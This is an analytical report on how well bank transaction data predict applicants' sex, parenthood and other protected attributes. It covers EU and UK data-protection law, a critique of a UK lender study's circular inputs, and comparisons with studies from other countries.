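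### Data protection law and the EU AI Act

EU law has no general ban on asking an applicant's sex. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars firms from processing "special categories" of data without a specific exception. The list of categories, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* prints beside the AI Act's text, covers data on health, genes, race and ethnicity, political, religious and philosophical views, union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. It does not include sex, marriage or parenthood. Britain kept the same list after leaving the EU.

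A lender in the EU or Britain can record sex for testing on the ordinary grounds for using personal data, such as a legitimate interest in checking for discrimination. It still has to tell applicants that it does so, collect no more than it needs and keep the label away from the people and systems that decide on loans. Family status needs more care in some cases, because pregnancy is health data and a record of both spouses' sexes reveals their sexual orientation.

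The EU AI Act's provision on data for bias testing has limited relevance to sex, because it only lifts the restriction on special categories of data, which do not include sex. It matters for a lender that also wants to test for ethnicity or pregnancy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the provision from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a in July 2026, so analyses of the earlier text, such as *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024), refer to a paragraph that has been deleted. The old text covered only firms that develop high-risk systems, a class that includes credit scoring of individuals. Article 4a also covers firms that use such systems and those that develop or use other AI.

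The firm must meet strict conditions, starting with showing that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It has to limit re-use, control and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to anyone else, which looks hard to reconcile with sending them to an outside auditor or a data intermediary.

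Article 4a allows testing but does not require it. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the separate duty on developers of high-risk systems to look for bias will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until someone substantially modifies them. For several years, many European lenders will therefore be allowed to collect sex labels without any duty under the AI Act to use them.

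## Predicting sex and children from 180 million UK transactions

Kim and colleagues obtained transaction data and sex labels from a British lender. They trained models to predict whether each applicant was a woman and whether the applicant had a child, and their best models reached an AUC of 0.917 on both questions. They concluded that leaving protected attributes out of a credit model is "futile" when a lender has data of this kind. That may well be right, but the scores are less direct evidence for it than they seem, because the researchers gave the sex predictor a column showing who received child benefit and gave the child predictor a column showing who was a woman.

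The paper dates from July 2023. Kim and colleagues revised it in 2024 for the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator. Abildgren (2024), of the Danish central bank, discussed it at the authority's research workshop in Paris that November. Kim and colleagues presented it in December 2025 at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The later versions cover regulation in more detail and add a simulation of a lender that accepts 20% of applicants, but the prediction scores are the same.

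### The lender and its applicants

The lender offers small loans, typically £500 to £1,000, mainly to people who work in the public sector. Applicants share their current account data through open banking, and the lender uses the payments to check whether they can afford the loan. It does not use credit scores. The dataset dates from February 2022 and contains more than 180 million transactions by about 100,000 people who had applied in the previous two years.

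The predictors probably used fewer people than that, because the age groups in the appendix to Kim and colleagues' paper add up to 61,318 applicants. The missing applicants presumably had records too short or sparse to keep.

The lender records sex for its identity checks but does not use it to decide on loans. Of the 61,318 applicants, 45,347 (74%) were women. The researchers identified applicants with children by their child benefit payments, and carers and disabled people by other benefit payments. By these rules, 37.5% of applicants had a child, 2.5% were carers and 8% had a disability.

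Like any label based on child benefit, the child label misses many fathers. Women made up 95% of the applicants who had it, which means that about 48% of the women and 7% of the men had it. The label may also over-represent poorer families, because it probably covers tax credits, which went to families on lower incomes, as well as child benefit. The researchers' feature list groups the two together, and applicants with the label received an average of £195 a month, when child benefit for two children came to about £152.

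### How the researchers trained the predictors

Kim and colleagues mainly studied financial trouble. They defined six yes-or-no indicators of it, such as a balance too low to absorb an unexpected £100 bill in most months, and trained models to predict each one from more than 100 features. They then used the same procedure to predict people's sex and whether they had children, caring responsibilities or a disability.

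They randomly put 80% of the applicants in a training set and 20% in a test set, with the same share of women in both. The training applicants' features came from one three-month period and the test applicants' features from the next three months, so a predictor could score well only if it worked for new people at a later date. Over three months, the monthly persistence score averages just two comparisons and volatility is calculated from only three figures, so these measures of routine were probably noisier than they would be over a year.

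A model trained on a sample that is 74% women can be right 74% of the time by predicting "woman" for everyone. To prevent this, the researchers randomly discarded members of the larger group from the training set until both groups were the same size. For sex, the published counts imply that they kept all of the roughly 12,800 men and an equal number of women, discarding some 23,500 women. The training set had only about 1,200 carers, so the model for carers was trained on those and an equal number of the nearly 48,000 other people. The test set kept its natural proportions, so the results reflect the lender's actual mix of applicants.

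The researchers chose each model's settings by ten-fold cross-validation. They split the training set into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

They compared three algorithms:

- Logistic regression gives each feature one weight and adds up the results. By itself, it can't represent a payment that suggests a woman only in combination with some other payment.
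- A random forest trains many decision trees, each on a random part of the data, and averages their answers. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they spend more than £50 a month on clothes, so it can represent combinations.
- XGBoost also uses decision trees but builds them in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left.

### The scores

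The table gives each model's AUC on the test applicants.

| Attribute | Share of applicants | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 74% | 0.832 | 0.896 | 0.917 |
| Has a child | 37.5% | 0.824 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Carer | 2.5% | 0.895 | 0.945 | 0.918 |
| Disability | 8% | 0.796 | 0.885 | 0.864 |

XGBoost gave the woman the higher score in about 92 of every 100 woman-man pairs. Logistic regression did so in about 83, making about twice as many errors. A tester who tried only logistic regression, the traditional method in credit scoring, would have underestimated how much these features reveal. The standard deviations for sex are 0.002 to 0.004, so the differences between the algorithms are unlikely to be due to chance. The carer scores are less certain because the test set had only about 300 carers.

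Sex was also slightly easier to predict than any of the six indicators of financial trouble. XGBoost's AUC for those ranged from 0.819 for too little disposable income to 0.911 for heavy gambling.

Kim and colleagues also report precision and recall. Recall is the share of a group's members that the model identifies, and precision is the share of the people it assigns to the group who belong there. For sex, XGBoost had a recall of 0.836, a precision of 0.774 and an accuracy of 0.815, meaning that it classified 81.5% of applicants correctly. These three numbers are consistent if recall and precision are each an average of one figure for women and one for men. If they were figures for women alone, they would imply an accuracy of only about 70%. The next table shows what the averages imply for 1,000 test applicants.

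| | Model says woman | Model says man | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 740 women | 586 | 154 | 79% |
| 260 men | 31 | 229 | 88% |
| Precision | 95% | 60% | |

The model is right about 95% of the people it classifies as women, but 40% of the people it classifies as men are women. This is mostly because the sample has 740 women for every 260 men, so even though the model misses only a fifth of the women, they make up a large share of the people it classifies as men. If the lender had equal numbers of women and men and the recall stayed the same, precision would be 87% for women and 81% for men. Unlike the AUC, precision depends on a lender's mix of applicants, so it is hard to compare between lenders.

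The two measures can differ widely, as they do for carers. The random forest's AUC of 0.945 is the highest in the table. Yet by the same calculation, among 1,000 applicants of whom 25 are carers, it would correctly label about 22 carers and wrongly label about 137 other people. Only one in seven of the people labelled as carers would be one. These errors matter to a firm that wants to act on individual guesses, for example by advertising to carers. They offer less reassurance about a credit model, which can score carers lower on average without identifying any particular carer.

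### What the customer segments show

Many firms sort customers into segments and set offers, prices or credit limits for each segment. Kim and colleagues tested whether this sorting would unintentionally separate women and parents from other applicants.

They first used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated columns with a smaller set of combined ones, and kept 15 components that preserved 78.1% of the variation in the data. Then they ran k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the applicants, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until the groups settle. Two standard checks of how many groups fit the data both pointed to five. The researchers named each group and then looked up who was in it.

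| Cluster | Share of applicants | Women (rounded) | Child-related benefits, monthly average | Average balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Credit User | 19.4% | 70% | £0 | £74 |
| The Financially Resilient | 15.9% | 50% | £0.40 | £103 |
| The Financially Secure | 19.0% | 80% | £95 | £662 |
| The Young and Challenged | 16.7% | 60% | £1 | £52 |
| The Beneficiary | 29.1% | 100% | £187 | £89 |

The Beneficiary cluster is almost entirely women. Its members received an average of £187 a month in child-related benefits, close to the £195 average among all recipients, so nearly all of them must have received some. A lender that offered this cluster smaller loans would in practice be offering them to mothers, even if it had deleted the sex column.

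The effect on women in general is less clear, because the Financially Secure, the segment with the healthiest finances, is also about 80% women. Roughly half of its members received child-related benefits. A lender that favoured this segment over the Beneficiaries would mostly be favouring some women, including some mothers, over others. Segments can reflect combinations of attributes, such as being a mother who is often overdrawn, that a comparison of all women with all men would miss.

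However, the clusters don't show that ordinary spending alone can separate out mothers, because the researchers left sex out of the clustering but included benefits. The clusters also seem to reflect whether people have a zero in a few columns. The Financially Resilient spent an average of £0.00 on buy now, pay later, and the Young and Challenged spent £0.00 on insurance and pensions, so hardly anyone in those clusters can have spent anything on them. Hardly anyone in three of the five clusters received child benefit. If the lender had removed the benefit columns first, k-means would probably have drawn different groups, and it is unknown whether one of them would still have been nearly all women.

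### Each predictor's strongest input

Kim and colleagues calculated feature importances from the XGBoost models to show which features the predictors used. Each question in a decision tree splits a group of applicants in two, and a useful question leaves the two new groups less mixed than the original. A feature's importance is its share of the total reduction in mixing, so all the importances add up to 1.

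The most important input to each predictor was the attribute that the other one predicted. In the sex predictor, having a child had an importance of 0.611, while the next two features, having pet insurance and spending on fashion and beauty, had 0.013 each. In the child predictor, being female had an importance of 0.489, followed by living with parents (0.077), spending on children and school (0.064) and age (0.023).

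The sex predictor used a "has a child" column, which a lender with open banking data could create by searching for child benefit payments. If the lender keeps those payments, the AUC of 0.917 is a fair estimate of how well its data reveal sex, provided its applicants resemble the people in this dataset. This is true even if most of the predictor's accuracy came from the child column, because a credit model can use that column in the same way. But the score does not measure how much someone's shopping alone reveals.

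The child score has a less obvious use. The predictor needs each applicant's sex as an input, which a blind lender does not have, and a lender that can see child benefit does not need to predict who receives it. That leaves lenders that know applicants' sex but cannot see their benefits, and such lenders must be rare. The researchers must have removed the child benefit column from the inputs, because a model that had it would have scored close to 1. They do not say whether they also removed the payments from total benefits and total income, which could still reveal who receives them.

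The carer and disability predictors have the same flaw. Each label was the strongest input for predicting the other (0.252 for predicting carers and 0.253 for predicting disability). The researchers suggest that some carers receive disability benefits on behalf of the person they look after. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.334 between the two labels, which implies that about two thirds of the carers also had the disability label. Many people in the disability group may therefore not be disabled themselves.

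### How much the child column can explain

An importance of 0.611 does not mean that 61% of the predictor's success came from child benefit. The published counts allow a better estimate. They imply that about 48% of women and 7% of men had the child label, so random woman-man pairs would divide like this:

| Who has the child label | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the woman | 45% |
| Neither | 48% |
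| Both | 3% |
| Only the man | 4% |

Ranking people by the label alone would order a woman and a man correctly when only the woman has the label, incorrectly when only the man has it, and at random otherwise. That gives an AUC of about 0.70, far below 0.917.

The same table gives a lower bound on how well the predictor did without the label. In 52 of every 100 pairs, at least one person had the label. The predictor ranked about 92 of the 100 pairs correctly, so even if it got all 52 pairs with a label right, it must have ranked at least 40 of the 48 without one correctly. Its AUC among applicants who received no child benefit was therefore at least 0.83, and probably higher, since it is unlikely to have ranked all 52 correctly.

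By the same calculation, sex alone would give an AUC of about 0.67 for the child label. To reach 0.917 overall, the child predictor must have had an AUC of at least about 0.85 at separating women who received child benefit from women who did not. Some of that accuracy came from age and from whether the applicant lived with their parents, which the lender took from the application form.

These estimates use rounded figures and assume the test applicants had about the same mix of labels as the whole sample. They suggest the circular inputs raised the scores by less than the importances imply. Other features clearly carried a lot of information about sex, but the published results don't show how much of it came from ordinary spending.

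### The rerun that would settle it

Removing the suspect columns, retraining the predictors and comparing the scores on the same test applicants would test this directly. Four versions of the comparison would distinguish between the possible explanations.

| Predictor | Columns to remove | Lender it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, as published | None | One that uses benefit payments |
| Sex, without benefits | The child, carer and disability labels, and all benefit money, including in total and disposable income | One that deletes benefit payments |
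| Sex, general behaviour only | The same, plus spending on children and school, age and housing status | One that keeps only general spending and routine |
| Child, without sex | Sex and all benefit money | A blind lender that has deleted benefit payments |

The second version matters most to lenders, because deleting benefit payments is the obvious precaution. If the AUC stayed near 0.9, deleting them would achieve very little. If it fell to 0.75, deletion would remove much of the information, but not all. The estimate for people without child benefit suggests that the AUC would stay above 0.8. Mothers whose benefit payments were deleted would still have school payments and larger grocery bills, so the predictor would probably still rank many of them correctly. But this is a guess from published totals, and Kim and colleagues did not report such a run when they revised the paper.

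The fourth version would show whether a lender could recover the child label from spending after deleting it. It would still predict who receives child benefit, so a fairer test of parenthood would need survey answers from at least some applicants, especially men.

None of this requires new transaction data. The researchers could also repeat the clustering without the benefit columns and see whether one cluster was still almost entirely women.

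### Limits of the sample

The applicants needed a small loan and chose a lender that does not check credit scores. Many were under financial strain. Of the applicants, 67.4% had been overdrawn on at least one day in more than half of their months, and 28.3% averaged at least one returned direct debit a month. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants are poorer than average and mostly work in the public sector, but see some value in studying people for whom models built for the majority tend to work badly.

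The scores could be higher or lower elsewhere. Nearly half of the women in this sample received child benefit, which made the marker unusually useful. A bank with older or richer customers would see fewer of these payments, but richer customers also have more choice in how they spend, and their purchases might differ more by sex. The men in the sample may also be unusual, since only about one applicant in four was a man. A lender should run the test on its own applicants before relying on the figure of 0.917.

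Another problem is that the applications date from the two years up to February 2022, which included Britain's pandemic lockdowns. Shops and restaurants closed for months, schools shut for most pupils and people bought more online. A predictor trained on that period could do better or worse on today's transactions, and a test three months later is too soon to show which.

The lender also saw only one current account per applicant, so someone who pays for groceries from an account at another bank would seem to buy none. Excluding accounts with short histories or few transactions probably raised the prediction scores, because those accounts give a model less data. A lender would still have to assess loan applicants with such accounts.

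The loans were too recent for the researchers to see who repaid them, so they could not train a model on defaults. For the simulated 20% acceptance rule, they ranked applicants by predicted financial trouble instead. The study therefore does not show whether a real credit model would give weight to the features that reveal sex.

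## What other financial records reveal

The UK scores leave it unclear how well ordinary spending predicts sex without the child benefit column, and whether the applicants of one British small-loan lender are typical. Records from other countries help with both questions. Card payments in Russia, which had no child benefit column, predicted sex about as well as bank payments did in Britain. Taiwanese repayment records predicted it poorly. The evidence on family status is more mixed. A large US study predicted marital status fairly well, but researchers have had little success forecasting births and separations.

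### Card payments in Russia

Much of the published work on predicting sex from payments uses a single dataset, which the Russian bank Sberbank released for a competition. *Event sequence metric learning* (Babaev, Kireev and colleagues, 2020) describes it as 6.8 million anonymised transactions by 15,000 people, 8,400 of them labelled by sex. Each transaction has a date, an amount, a type (such as a cash deposit at a machine) and a merchant category code, which shows the shop's line of business. The data include no payment descriptions, so nobody could search them for "child benefit", though one of the type codes might pick out some state payments.

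Simple features already do well on these data. In *LATTE*, Fadeev, Mollaev and colleagues (2025) gave plain totals and averages to a boosted-tree model, the same family as XGBoost, and got an AUC of 0.877 on the 10% of labelled people they held back for testing. Vectors from contrastive training, which compares slices of customers' histories, reached only 0.882. The researchers' own method reached 0.900. It has a language model write a short description of each customer from summary statistics, then trains the network to match those descriptions.

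Sakhno, Sergeev and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery*, got 0.898 on the same dataset by adding features that a language model proposed to the contrastive vectors. On a private banking dataset with millions of customers, their score for sex, presumably also an AUC, was 0.901, compared with 0.898 for the vectors alone.

The AUC for predicting sex from card payments therefore seems to have levelled off at about 0.90. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because the test set had only 840 people (a tenth of 8,400), which gives an AUC near 0.9 a standard error of about 0.01. For the same reason, the gap between 0.900 in Russia and 0.917 in Britain means little.

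The 0.877 matters more to a lender than the 0.900 because it suggests that the UK predictor could have done without most of the information in child benefit payments. It also suggests that a lender can build features that reveal sex without a neural network. The comparison is between different customers in two countries, so it can't replace rerunning the UK predictors without the benefit columns.

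Sakhno and colleagues also looked at the kinds of features their language model proposed for each task. For predicting sex, about 45% of the proposed features concerned amounts and about 40% concerned spending categories. For predicting age, about 65% concerned general activity. These percentages don't measure how much each kind of feature improved the predictions.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the result holds in other countries. *Realism VS Accuracy* (2026) found only three public transaction datasets with long histories, enough customers and no obvious faults. Only one of them, the Sberbank competition data, is meant for predicting sex. Banks rarely release such records, for good privacy reasons, so most other evidence comes from companies studying their own customers.

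### North American accounts

The largest study with labels for marital status is *Fusing Multifaceted Transaction Data for User Modeling and Demographic Prediction* (Resheff and Shahar, 2017), by two researchers at the software company Intuit. It used records of 682,799 users of a US personal finance program, all of whom had demographic details on file. The inputs were the categories of their purchases, the names of the merchants, and the number and type of their accounts. The table compares the reported accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer.

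| What they predicted | Always guessing the commonest answer | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 68.0% | 82.1% | 86.2% |
| Marital status | 45.5% | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| Number of children in the household | 50.1% | 62.3% | 65.8% |

The neural network removed more than half of the errors that guessing would make for sex and marital status, but less than a third for number of children. Part of the reason is that it is harder to predict how many children someone has than whether they have any. But the result also fits the suspicion that the UK child predictor scored high partly because its label marked recipients of child benefit, nearly all of whom were women. Most of the US users were men, and the data recorded their children whether or not any benefit was paid into their account.

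Marital status may be easier to infer because account records show it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives the number of joint accounts and a change of surname as an example of stand-ins for marriage. Resheff and Shahar's model had data on the type and number of accounts, which may have included some of this information.

The open banking model that Polleti and colleagues trained on ten million US and Canadian accounts is much newer, but its results for sex are hard to use. They tested it on a separate set of 385,012 accounts, with sex labelled by first name, and rescaled accuracy so that the worst method scored 0 and the best scored 1. Their two text models, DistilBERT and BERT, scored 1.00 and 0.97, the contrastive method scored 0.76, and hand-made features scored 0.00. These scores don't show how accurate each method was. For example, the contrastive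 method's 0.76 would mean 77.6% accuracy if the worst and best methods were right 70% and 80% of the time, but 79.8% if they were right 79% and 80% of the time.

The text models could usually process fewer than 20 transactions, yet they predicted sex better than totals computed over the whole history, so the wording of a payment probably carries much information about sex. Some of that information may come from the account holder's own name, because the text models were also far better than the contrastive method at predicting which of 50 common first names the holder had (1.00 and 0.94 against 0.11). Polleti and colleagues removed personal identifiers, but they note that it is hard to guarantee that free text contains none.

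They also fed every set of features to a logistic regression, which probably put the hand-made ones at a disadvantage. In the UK data, hand-made features did much better with decision trees than with logistic regression. Fadeev and colleagues, who used boosted trees, found almost no difference between hand-made features and contrastive vectors.

The notes customers write on payments can also be revealing. Stobaugh and Murthy (2023), in *Predicting Gender and Political Affiliation Using Mobile Payment Data*, collected 21 million public payments on Venmo, a US app for sending money to friends, and predicted users' gender from the content of the payments with an accuracy of 0.91. A lender would rarely have Venmo notes, but bank transfers often contain similar notes, such as "half rent".

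### Births, marriages and separations

Bank records may also reveal changes in family status before the customer reports them. The most detailed study, later published as a journal article, is in Beyer Díaz's doctoral thesis, *Data-driven Innovations in the Financial Services Sector* (2024). It covers 760,438 customers of a large European financial firm. Beyer Díaz used twelve monthly summaries of each customer's accounts to predict what would happen in the following six months. The thesis compares XGBoost, which used averages over the year, with a neural network that processed the months in order.

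| Event | How the firm knew | Customers included | Had the event within six months | AUC, XGBoost | AUC, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Changed address | Aged 19–42 | 7.67% | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Marriage or civil union | Changed civil status | Single, aged 25–45 | 1.72% | 0.616 | 0.634 |
| Separation or divorce | Changed civil status | In a relationship, aged 29–45 | 0.82% | 0.596 | 0.620 |
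| Birth of a child | New date of birth in the household | Aged 25–38 | 0.30% | 0.579 | 0.620 |

These scores are low. Births were 3.2 times as common as average among the tenth of customers whom the neural network rated most likely to have a child, but that is still only about one customer in a hundred.

The birth result comes closest here to testing whether bank data reveal pregnancy. A child born within six months after the last monthly summary had been conceived at least three months before it. The model should therefore have been able to use any early change in either parent's spending, but it detected little.

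The dates are less exact than this suggests, because the firm recorded an event when the customer reported it. A wedding in March that the customer mentioned in June counted as a June event, with the wedding bills already in the data. Some of the events forecast had probably already happened. The firm also recorded births for only 0.3% of customers aged 25 to 38 in half a year, far below the actual birth rate at that age. If the unreported births were a random sample of all births, they would barely lower the AUC, because the customers who had them would make up only a few per cent of the group without a recorded birth. But customers who tell their bank about a baby may not be typical.

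The inputs included age, civil status and living situation, so the payments alone would have scored lower. But the limited transaction data lowered the AUC. Only 46 of the 245 features came from transactions, and most were broad monthly totals, such as fees or business travel, which are much coarser than the payee names or spending categories a lender gets through open banking. Restricting each test to a narrow age range also lowered the AUC, because age then did little to separate likely parents from everyone else.

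Finer transaction data seem to help predict life events. *Leveraging fine-grained transaction data for customer life event predictions* (de Caigny, Coussement and de Bock, 2020) used about 60 million debit payments from 132,000 customers to more than 1.5 million payees. It treated customers who paid the same payees as similar, so someone who starts paying the same businesses as recent parents would look more like a recent parent. The models predicted moves, births, new relationships and separations better than chance, and did best when they combined the payments with ordinary customer data. The payments accounted for most of the variable importance for three of the four events.

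Forecasting births further ahead is difficult even with much better data. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers used Dutch surveys and population registers to predict who would have a child within three years. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76 with the survey and 0.59 with the registers. In simulations, the highest possible score was roughly 0.9, because conception is partly a matter of chance. That limit matters less to a lender whose applicant is already pregnant. The lender's data might then show the pregnancy, and the published evidence on that is Beyer Díaz's 0.62.

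The FinTech Futures column *Til a mortgage do us part* describes a firm that told a conference it could predict divorce from banking patterns, but the column gives no accuracy figure. It also mentions proposals that mortgage lenders should look at 24 months of bank statements instead of three. A longer history would include more weddings, births and separations that had already happened, which are probably much easier to detect than future ones.

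### Repayment records in Taiwan

Traditional credit data reveal much less. Navya and colleagues tried to predict sex from a public dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, which contains each customer's credit limit, age, education and marital status, along with six months of bills, payments and repayment delays. They tried twelve combinations of two algorithms, three ways of correcting for the small number of defaults, and inputs with or without the personal characteristics. The highest AUC was 0.65.

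Age was the strongest predictor of gender, followed by marital status, and the set-ups that included them did better than those with only financial columns. The financial columns alone must therefore have scored below 0.65, although the paper's abstract gives that as the score for non-sensitive and financial features. Among the financial columns, the credit limit and the latest bill were the most informative. Navya and colleagues say the card data allow gender to be reconstructed with "high fidelity", which is too strong for an AUC of 0.65. A predictor with that AUC ranks a randomly chosen woman and man in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

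A repayment field records how someone handles a debt, not what they buy. The 19 financial columns also repeat one another, because an unpaid balance in one month is still on the next month's bill. A spending record offers many more clues that are at least partly separate. Suppose that each clue separates women from men by a fifth of a standard deviation, and that the clues are independent and follow a normal distribution within each sex. The AUC of *k* clues together is then

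AUC = Φ(0.2 × √*k* ÷ √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. One clue gives 0.56, which is hardly better than guessing. Seven give 0.65, as in Taiwan, and 80 give 0.90, as in Russia.

Men's and women's spending can look alike on a chart even when a model can use it to infer sex. *Sequences of purchases in credit card data reveal life styles* (2017) compared card users by sex, income and age and found a similar mix of purchase types in each group. A difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would be hard to see in such a comparison, but a model can combine dozens of differences that small.

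The Taiwanese and UK customers differ in more than their data, so the type of record may not explain the whole gap between 0.65 and 0.917. Measuring how much the type of record explains would require testing both kinds on the same people. A lender that is adding open banking data to its credit files can do this by training one model to predict sex from the old features, one from the new and one from both. If it tested its credit files some years ago and found that they barely predicted sex, it can infer almost nothing from that result about transaction data.

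### How the studies compare

| Study | Records | Attribute and source of label | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | UK bank accounts | Sex, identity checks | 61,318 | AUC 0.917, with a child benefit label as input |
| Fadeev and colleagues | Russian bank cards | Sex, competition data | 8,400 | AUC 0.900; 0.877 with simple totals |
| Sakhno and colleagues | Private banking data | Sex, source not given | Millions | 0.901 |
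| Resheff and Shahar | US personal finance program | Sex, user details on file | 682,799 | 86.2% correct; 68.0% by guessing |
| Resheff and Shahar | US personal finance program | Marital status, user details on file | 682,799 | 75.4% correct; 45.5% by guessing |
| Polleti and colleagues | US and Canadian bank accounts | Sex, first names | Up to 385,012 | Relative scores only |
| Navya and colleagues | Taiwanese credit card bills and repayments | Sex, public dataset | 30,000 | AUC up to 0.65 |
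| Beyer Díaz | European firm's monthly summaries | Birth within six months, customer reports | About 180,000 | AUC 0.62 |

The accuracy figures can't be converted into AUCs without more information, so the US rows show only that prediction was well above guessing.

### What probably varies by country

Everyday spending probably predicts sex in most places where people pay by card, though nobody has tested many countries with the same method. Predictions that depend on benefits should vary much more between countries. In Britain, regular child benefit payments are a clue to both parenthood and sex. In the United States, families usually get the federal child tax credit through their annual tax return, so three months of transactions will often not include it. A US lender would have to rely on nursery fees, children's shops and similar purchases.

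Joint accounts probably make sex harder to predict and marriage easier. When partners keep separate accounts, regular transfers between them may reveal the relationship instead.

A cash withdrawal record shows the amount and perhaps the place, but not whether the money went on nappies or a bet. A model that predicts sex or family status from transactions should therefore be less accurate in countries where people still pay mostly in cash. Its accuracy could rise as they switch to cards, even if their habits stay the same.

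Even an account with few transactions can be revealing. At the Japanese bank that Mitsuhashi and colleagues studied, customers averaged only about five transactions in six months, whereas the UK researchers required at least ten a month. Yet the bank's language model could attach labels such as "homeowner adapting to a life-stage change" based on a payee's name and the direction of the payment. With so few payments, a predictor can't combine dozens of weak clues, but a single payment to a maternity clinic would still be a strong clue.

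## Finding which features carry the signal

A lender that can predict sex from its features still has to decide which features to keep. Searching for one responsible feature rarely works, because dozens of ordinary columns may each hold a little of the signal. Standard importance scores can also rate a revealing feature near zero if another column contains the same information. Deleting features in groups and retraining the model that predicts sex each time is safer.

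### How weak clues add up

Bayes' rule shows how clues combine. In its odds form,

odds after the clues = odds before × likelihood ratio of each clue

The odds here are the probability that an applicant is a woman divided by the probability that the applicant is a man. A clue's likelihood ratio is how many times more common it is among women than among men. In an invented example, the ratios are 1.3 for not gambling, 1.6 for regular fashion spending and 4 for receiving child benefit, and their product is 8.32. If half of a lender's applicants are women, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 8.32 to 1 for an applicant with all three clues, a probability of 89% (8.32 ÷ 9.32).

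At a lender like the one in the UK study, where 74% of applicants are women, the odds that an applicant is a woman start at 0.74 ÷ 0.26, or 2.85 to 1. The same three clues raise them to 23.7 to 1, a probability of 96%.

Not having the child label is also evidence of an applicant's sex. In the UK data, about 48% of the women and 7% of the men had the label, so it was about 7 times as common among women. Women were 0.56 times as likely as men to lack it (52 ÷ 93), so its absence lowers the chance that an applicant is a woman from 74% to 61%.

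Real clues overlap, so multiplying their ratios exaggerates the result. Suppose parents gamble less than other people and spend more on clothes. Once the lender knows that someone receives child benefit, these two clues add less, and their ratios might fall to 1.1 and 1.2. The product is then 5.28, and for a lender half of whose customers are parents, the probability is 84% instead of 89%. An attribute predictor learns these overlaps from the data, so training one is better than multiplying ratios.

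### Gambling as a sign of sex and of risk

Gambling is probably the hardest feature to decide on, because it is evidence about money trouble as well as sex.

Gambling is a weak clue to sex. According to Salad Money's *Irresponsible lenders fuelling jump in harmful gambling*, the British lender turned down 38.1% of male applicants and 25.4% of female applicants for gambling in early 2024. Women were therefore 1.2 times as likely as men to pass its gambling check (74.6% against 61.9%). Used alone to predict sex, the check would have an AUC of 0.56. In Kim and colleagues' data, the correlation between gambling spend and being female was −0.116, which suggests a similar AUC, about 0.57, if spending followed a normal distribution.

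Gambling spend is far from normally distributed, though. In *Across the Bettor-Verse*, Ghaharian, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied bank data from about a million UK users of a credit scoring service. The median gambler lost £95 over the year, while small groups making up about 3% of gamblers bet far more. Men and younger people were more likely to be in those groups. A few very large totals can dominate a correlation calculated in pounds, so a yes-or-no column for heavy gambling may predict sex better than the correlation suggests. In *Scaling Up the Evidence*, Murphy and Muggleton (2025) point out that bank data miss cash bets and that this sample contains only people seeking a credit rating.

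Gambling is also linked to men in the United States, where a 2025 survey cited by CBS News found that more than two thirds of people who had bet with an online sportsbook in the past year were men. YouGov's *Digital Gamblers* (2025) found that gamblers, identified from banking data, were more likely than average to be single and less likely to be parents. In the UK data, however, the correlation between gambling spend and having a child was only −0.045.

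Sex can also help predict spending behavior. When Kim and colleagues predicted which applicants were gamblers, sex was the second strongest input, with an importance of 0.045. The strongest was burstiness in flexible spending, at 0.085, but that measure includes the bets themselves because the researchers count gambling as flexible spending.

The evidence that gambling is associated with later hardship is stronger. Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, in *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes*, used records from Lloyds Banking Group, the UK's largest retail bank. For the financial outcomes, they took a random sample of 102,195 customers and compared each month's gambling with what happened the following month. When gambling's share of spending was 10 percentage points higher, customers were 51.5% more likely to take a payday loan, a rise from 0.97% of customers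 to 1.47%, and 97.5% more likely to miss a mortgage payment. The researchers controlled for age, gender and income, so the association did not simply reflect differences between men and women. They do not claim that gambling caused the hardship.

A change in US law provides better evidence of cause. *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the share of people with a debt at least 90 days overdue rose by about 0.3 percentage points after states legalised mobile sports betting. About 3% of people took up betting as a result. If the whole rise came from them, their delinquency rate rose by about 10 percentage points, roughly doubling from a baseline of 10.7%.

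A Swedish study of actual loans had less clear results. Håkansson (2020), in *Role of Gambling in Payback Failure in Consumer Credit*, examined 48,197 loans and found that 12% defaulted whether or not the borrower had gambled in the previous 180 days. The total amount gambled did not predict default either, but short, intense bursts of gambling did slightly. Among first loans, 6% of those that defaulted followed a recent burst of at least three deposits in three days worth 10,000 kronor (about €1,000) or more, compared with 5% of the others. The study covers only loans that were granted, so if the lender had already rejected the heaviest gamblers, the link would look weaker than it is.

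A lender should therefore check on its own loans whether gambling predicts default and which measure of gambling predicts it best. A column for intense bursts of gambling might predict default better than total gambling spending, but it might reveal at least as much about sex, since men are also over-represented among heavy gamblers.

### Other spending, benefits and timing

The table lists average monthly spending for the five customer segments in Kim and colleagues' data, ordered by their share of women. It shows roughly how other spending varies with that share.

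| Segment | Women (rounded) | Fashion and beauty | Groceries | Buy now, pay later | Child and school | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially Resilient | 50% | £65 | £293 | £0 | £3 | £233 |
| Young and Challenged | 60% | £60 | £229 | £24 | £2 | £206 |
| Credit User | 70% | £96 | £330 | £61 | £5 | £134 |
| Financially Secure | 80% | £120 | £536 | £56 | £10 | £255 |
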